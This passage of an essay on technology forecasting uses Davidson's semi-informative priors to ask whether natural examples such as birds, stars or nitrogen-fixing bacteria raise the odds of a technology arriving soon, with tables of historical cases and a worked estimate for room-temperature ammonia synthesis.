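1 − (369/370 × 370/371 × … × 388/389) = 1 − 369/389 ≈ 5.1 per cent

So people achieve about 29 of the 867 remaining goals, or 3.4 per cent.

Now suppose nature already does the thing, so the forecaster starts with only a 2 per cent chance that it is impossible. Of 1,000 such goals, 980 are possible, and people have still not achieved 794 of those after 70 years. With the 20 impossible goals, that leaves 814, of which people achieve about 41, or 5.0 per cent, in the next 20 years.

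The natural example has raised the odds from 3.4 to 5.0 per cent. Even certainty that the goal was possible would raise them only to 5.1 per cent. To expect success soon, a forecaster needs evidence that the hazard rate is high, such as a prototype that nearly works or a limiting quantity that is improving quickly. If such evidence justified a steady 3 per cent chance each year, the odds over 20 years would be 46 per cent.

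AGI research turned 70 in 2026, but 5 per cent would be a very poor forecast for AGI by 2046. The calculation counts the failure to build AGI so far but leaves out everything AI systems have learned to do in that time, including original mathematics. Davidson says his own figures have the same limitation, and he meant them as a starting point for people to adjust.

Median dates can make the natural example look more informative than it is. If a forecaster starts with a 30 per cent chance that the technology is impossible, the probability that somebody has built it reaches 50 per cent after about 1,200 years. With a starting chance of 2 per cent, that takes about 390 years. The difference of roughly 800 years has almost no bearing on a decision about the next 20 years.

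### How the inputs change the result

The table gives the chance of success in the next 20 years under different assumptions. The row on faster effort is based on Davidson's idea of measuring progress by the growth of a research field instead of by the calendar. A typical field grows by about 4 per cent a year, so he counts a year of 12 per cent growth in the number of researchers as three tries.

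| Assumptions | 30% prior chance of impossibility | 2% prior chance of impossibility |
|---|---|---|
| First-year chance 1/300, 70 failed years | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| First-year chance 1/1,000 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| First-year chance 1/100 | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| First-year chance 1/10 | 4.2% | 17.1% |
| Only 10 failed years | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| 400 failed years | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Three tries a year from now on | 9.1% | 13.6% |

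The first-year chance affects the result most but has the least evidence behind it. Tripling the rate of effort raises the odds more than removing nearly all doubt about whether the goal is possible. Davidson's results for AGI by 2036 follow the same pattern. His central estimate fell from 4.2 to 3.2 per cent when he gave a 20 per cent weight to AGI being impossible, but rose to 8 per cent when he counted the growth in researchers and to 15 per cent when he counted the growth in computation.

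The natural example makes the largest difference in the row for 1/10, where it quadruples the odds. After 70 years of failure at a goal that looked easy at first, a forecaster with serious doubts should start to suspect that it is impossible, while one who can see nature doing it should mostly conclude that it is harder than it looked. A firm sceptic who gave impossibility a 90 per cent chance would put the odds at about 0.4 per cent, so accepting the example would raise them twelvefold.

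A natural example can also raise the hazard rate, because engineers can study it. If that doubled the first-year chance to 1/150, the odds in the 2 per cent case would rise from 5.0 to 8.1 per cent, a bigger gain than from ruling out impossibility. But the forecaster would need a reason to think that studying nature helps that much. Watching buzzards probably saved the Wrights some time, but studying the Sun did very little for reactor design.

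A natural example may also attract effort. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to Davidson's report, calls a technology feasible if many experts think it will eventually be possible and a fair number think it may be possible within decades. Birds or brains can persuade experts only that the technology will eventually be possible.

A commenter on a copy of Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, objects that a "first trial" is not a clear-cut event and that the whole method is useless. Nobody can say exactly when the first trial happened, but with a first-year chance of 1/300, moving the start by a decade changes the 20-year odds by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

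Moving the start by centuries changes the estimate more. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* suggests starting the count when the event becomes much more likely than before, just as a count of years without a nuclear war starts when two countries have nuclear weapons. Davidson tried starting AGI research in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always wanted to automate their work. This reduced the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 0.22 per cent. When he gave less weight to years with little technological progress, the 7,000 years before 1956 counted as 139 tries and the estimate rose back to 3.1 per cent.

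To try the method on flight, suppose a forecaster had used it in 1888, the year of Le Conte's article. The forecaster might have counted 89 failed years since 1799, when Cayley engraved his fixed-wing design. With birds removing most of the doubt about whether flight was possible, the forecaster would have put the chance of success by 1908 at a little under 5 per cent. The Wrights flew in 1903. One success against those odds doesn't refute the method, but a forecaster who had also followed progress in engines and gliders would have had good reason to give a much higher estimate.

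### Goals with and without a natural example

If natural examples were a good guide to dates, people should have reached goals with a natural example sooner than goals without one. The table compares four goals that have a natural example with three that don't. Each goal has two possible start dates. The early one is when somebody proposed the goal or found the natural process, and the later one is when somebody had a workable approach or made a key discovery.

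| Goal | Natural example known at the time | Early start | Later start | Success | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight with a pilot | Birds | Leonardo, about 1488 | Cayley, 1799 | 1903 | 415 or 104 |
| Fusion power station | Stars | Eddington, 1920 | Spitzer, 1951 | Not yet | 106 or 75 so far |
| Competitive fuel from artificial photosynthesis | Leaves | Giacomo Ciamician, 1912 | Splitting water with a light-sensitive electrode, 1972 | Not yet | 114 or 54 so far |
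| Industrial nitrogen fixation at room temperature | Soil bacteria | Discovery of what the bacteria do, 1886 | First laboratory reactions, 1964 | Not yet | 140 or 62 so far |
| Balloon carrying people | None | Francesco Lana's airship design, 1670 | Joseph Montgolfier's first trials, 1782 | 1783 | 113 or 1 |
| Electric telegraph | None | Letter in the *Scots Magazine*, 1753 | Discovery that a current moves a compass needle, 1820 | 1837 | 84 or 17 |
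| Atomic bomb | None | H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, 1914 | Discovery of fission, 1938 | 1945 | 31 or 7 |

On either set of dates, the goals without a natural example seem to have taken less time. A natural example may lengthen the wait simply by making people want the technology earlier, so the dates don't show that it slows engineers down. Anyone can see a bird, so people wanted to fly long before they had the means. Hardly anybody wanted an atomic bomb until physicists had discovered that atoms contain a great deal of energy, and by then much of the work was done.

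The result also depends on using the same kind of start date throughout. If we count the balloon from Lana's design and the airplane from Wilbur Wright's first experiments in 1899, the balloon took 113 years and the airplane took four. Both start dates are defensible, but one could equally well argue that Lana's design has nothing to do with the Montgolfiers' hot-air balloon, because he wanted to lift a boat with copper spheres emptied of air, which the atmosphere would have crushed.

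Choosing different cases can reverse the comparison too. Human insulin had a natural example in the pancreas, and making it in bacteria took about ten years, from the first ideas for producing drugs with recombinant DNA in 1972 to a product in 1982. In 1895 Tsiolkovsky imagined a tower reaching into orbit. Nothing in nature resembles it, and after 131 years nobody has built one. The table's three goals without a natural example are all famous successes, which makes that group look better than it should.

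The wording of the goals adds another bias, because naming a goal after nature's method makes it easy to overlook a machine that does the job another way. Three of the four goals in the first group are still unfinished partly because they are defined like this. If the goal is to fix nitrogen by any method, the German chemist Fritz Haber achieved it in 1909 with heat and high pressure, 23 years after the discovery about bacteria. Solar panels connected to electrolysers already turn sunlight into hydrogen. With panels at 20 per cent efficiency and electrolysers at 70, they store about 14 per cent of the sunlight's energy as fuel, compared with about 1 per cent for a typical crop.

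It is even debatable which technologies had a natural example. The balloon arguably had one, since smoke rises and fish use a gas-filled bladder to float. Nerves carry electrical signals, as the telegraph does, although physiologists didn't work out how until after the telegraph was invented.

The atomic bomb has a loose natural counterpart, which nobody knew about in 1945. In 1972 French scientists found that uranium from the Oklo mine in Gabon contained less uranium-235, the kind that splits most easily, than normal. About 1.7 billion years ago, groundwater in the ore had slowed neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction, which continued on and off for a few hundred thousand years. The chemist Paul Kuroda had predicted in 1956 that such natural reactors were possible.

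In early 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent. Knowing about Oklo would have left almost no doubt that one could happen. But uranium-235 decays faster than the rest of natural uranium, and its share had fallen from about 3 per cent when Oklo was active to 0.7 per cent by 1939. Physicists would still have had to find out whether they could make a reactor work with the poorer uranium. Oklo also released its energy slowly, so it would not have shown that a bomb could explode.

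Seven cases picked because they are well known can't settle whether natural examples predict how quickly a technology is developed. A proper test would choose the goals before looking at the outcomes, include the abandoned ones and fix the rules for start dates in advance. AI Impacts' unfinished study would have been a step towards this.

### Scoring one goal: ammonia at room temperature

Nitrogen fixation is a good goal to try the whole procedure on, because the natural example is familiar and engineers are still some way from matching it. Fertiliser factories make ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at 400 to 500°C and well over 100 times atmospheric pressure. Bacteria in the roots of clover and soybeans make ammonia in ordinary soil.

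The goal has to be exact before anyone can estimate its odds. Here, it is a factory that, by the end of 2046, makes ammonia without living cells, below 50°C and near atmospheric pressure, and sells it at the price of ordinary ammonia. Living cells are excluded because some American farmers already buy gene-edited bacteria that supply part of their maize's nitrogen.

Bacteria show that the reaction can run under these conditions, but they do it slowly and over a wide area. A hectare of soybeans might fix 150 kilograms of nitrogen a year. A large factory makes 3,000 tonnes of ammonia a day, which contains about 900,000 tonnes of nitrogen over a year. Fixing that much with soybeans would take 6 million hectares, twice the area of Belgium. The bacteria are therefore good evidence about the chemistry but very weak evidence about price. They also removed little doubt, because chemists already knew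 from basic thermodynamics that nitrogen and hydrogen can form ammonia at room temperature. The difficulty is making them react fast enough.

Chemists then have to decide what to copy. The bacterial enzyme, nitrogenase, holds nitrogen on a cluster of iron, sulphur and molybdenum atoms. In 2003 Dmitry Yandulov and Richard Schrock at MIT used a simpler molybdenum compound to make ammonia at room temperature, but got fewer than eight molecules of ammonia per molybdenum atom before the compound stopped working. In 2019, 16 years later, Yoshiaki Nishibayashi's group in Tokyo reached 4,350, more than 500 times as many.

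A forecaster who tracked only that number would be far too hopeful. The Tokyo reaction gets its electrons from samarium diiodide, an expensive compound that it uses up. Each molecule of ammonia takes three molecules of it, and by weight that comes to

3 × 404 ÷ 17 ≈ 71 tonnes of samarium diiodide per tonne of ammonia

No improvement in the catalyst will make the ammonia affordable unless a factory can regenerate the compound cheaply or do without it. The limiting factor is probably the full cost of supplying electrons, including whatever chemical carries them.

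The natural conditions for fixing nitrogen are not a serious obstacle, unlike those in the Sun. Any factory can provide water and a temperature of 25°C. Oxygen destroys nitrogenase, so root nodules keep oxygen scarce, and engineers can do the same by using purified nitrogen, which is easy to produce. They can also study the enzyme directly, so they don't have to repeat its evolution.

The comparison of performance is more surprising. To make two molecules of ammonia, nitrogenase uses 16 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, and eight electrons, which are worth about as much energy as four molecules of hydrogen. At roughly 50 kilojoules per mole for ATP and 242 for hydrogen, the energy for 34 grams of ammonia is

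16 × 50 + 4 × 242 ≈ 1,770 kilojoules

or about 52 gigajoules per tonne. A good modern factory uses about 30, including the natural gas from which it makes its hydrogen. Working at room temperature doesn't save the bacteria any energy, so they are no evidence that it would save a factory any. The likelier advantage is a small, simple plant that can start and stop with the supply of solar power, for which the efficiency gap might not matter.

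There have been 62 failed years since the laboratory reactions of 1964. With a first-year chance of 1/300 and a 10 per cent prior chance that the goal is impossible, the chance of success by the end of 2046 is 4.6 per cent. If we lower the prior chance of impossibility to 2 per cent because of the bacteria, the chance of success rises to 5.1 per cent. With that lower prior and a first-year chance of 1/100, it would be 10.7 per cent.

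Cheap solar electricity and better catalysts are reasons to raise the estimated hazard rate, while the cost of the electrons and competition from Haber's process, which engineers have been improving for more than a century, are reasons to lower it. A forecast of somewhere between 3 and 10 per cent seems reasonable, and the bacteria account for perhaps half a percentage point of it.

A laboratory result could change that forecast much more than any further discovery about soybeans. If a laboratory ran a room-temperature cell for a year, using electricity to regenerate its chemicals, at a cost near that of ordinary ammonia, a forecaster might raise the annual chance of commercial success to 2 per cent. The chance over the following 20 years would be about 33 per cent.
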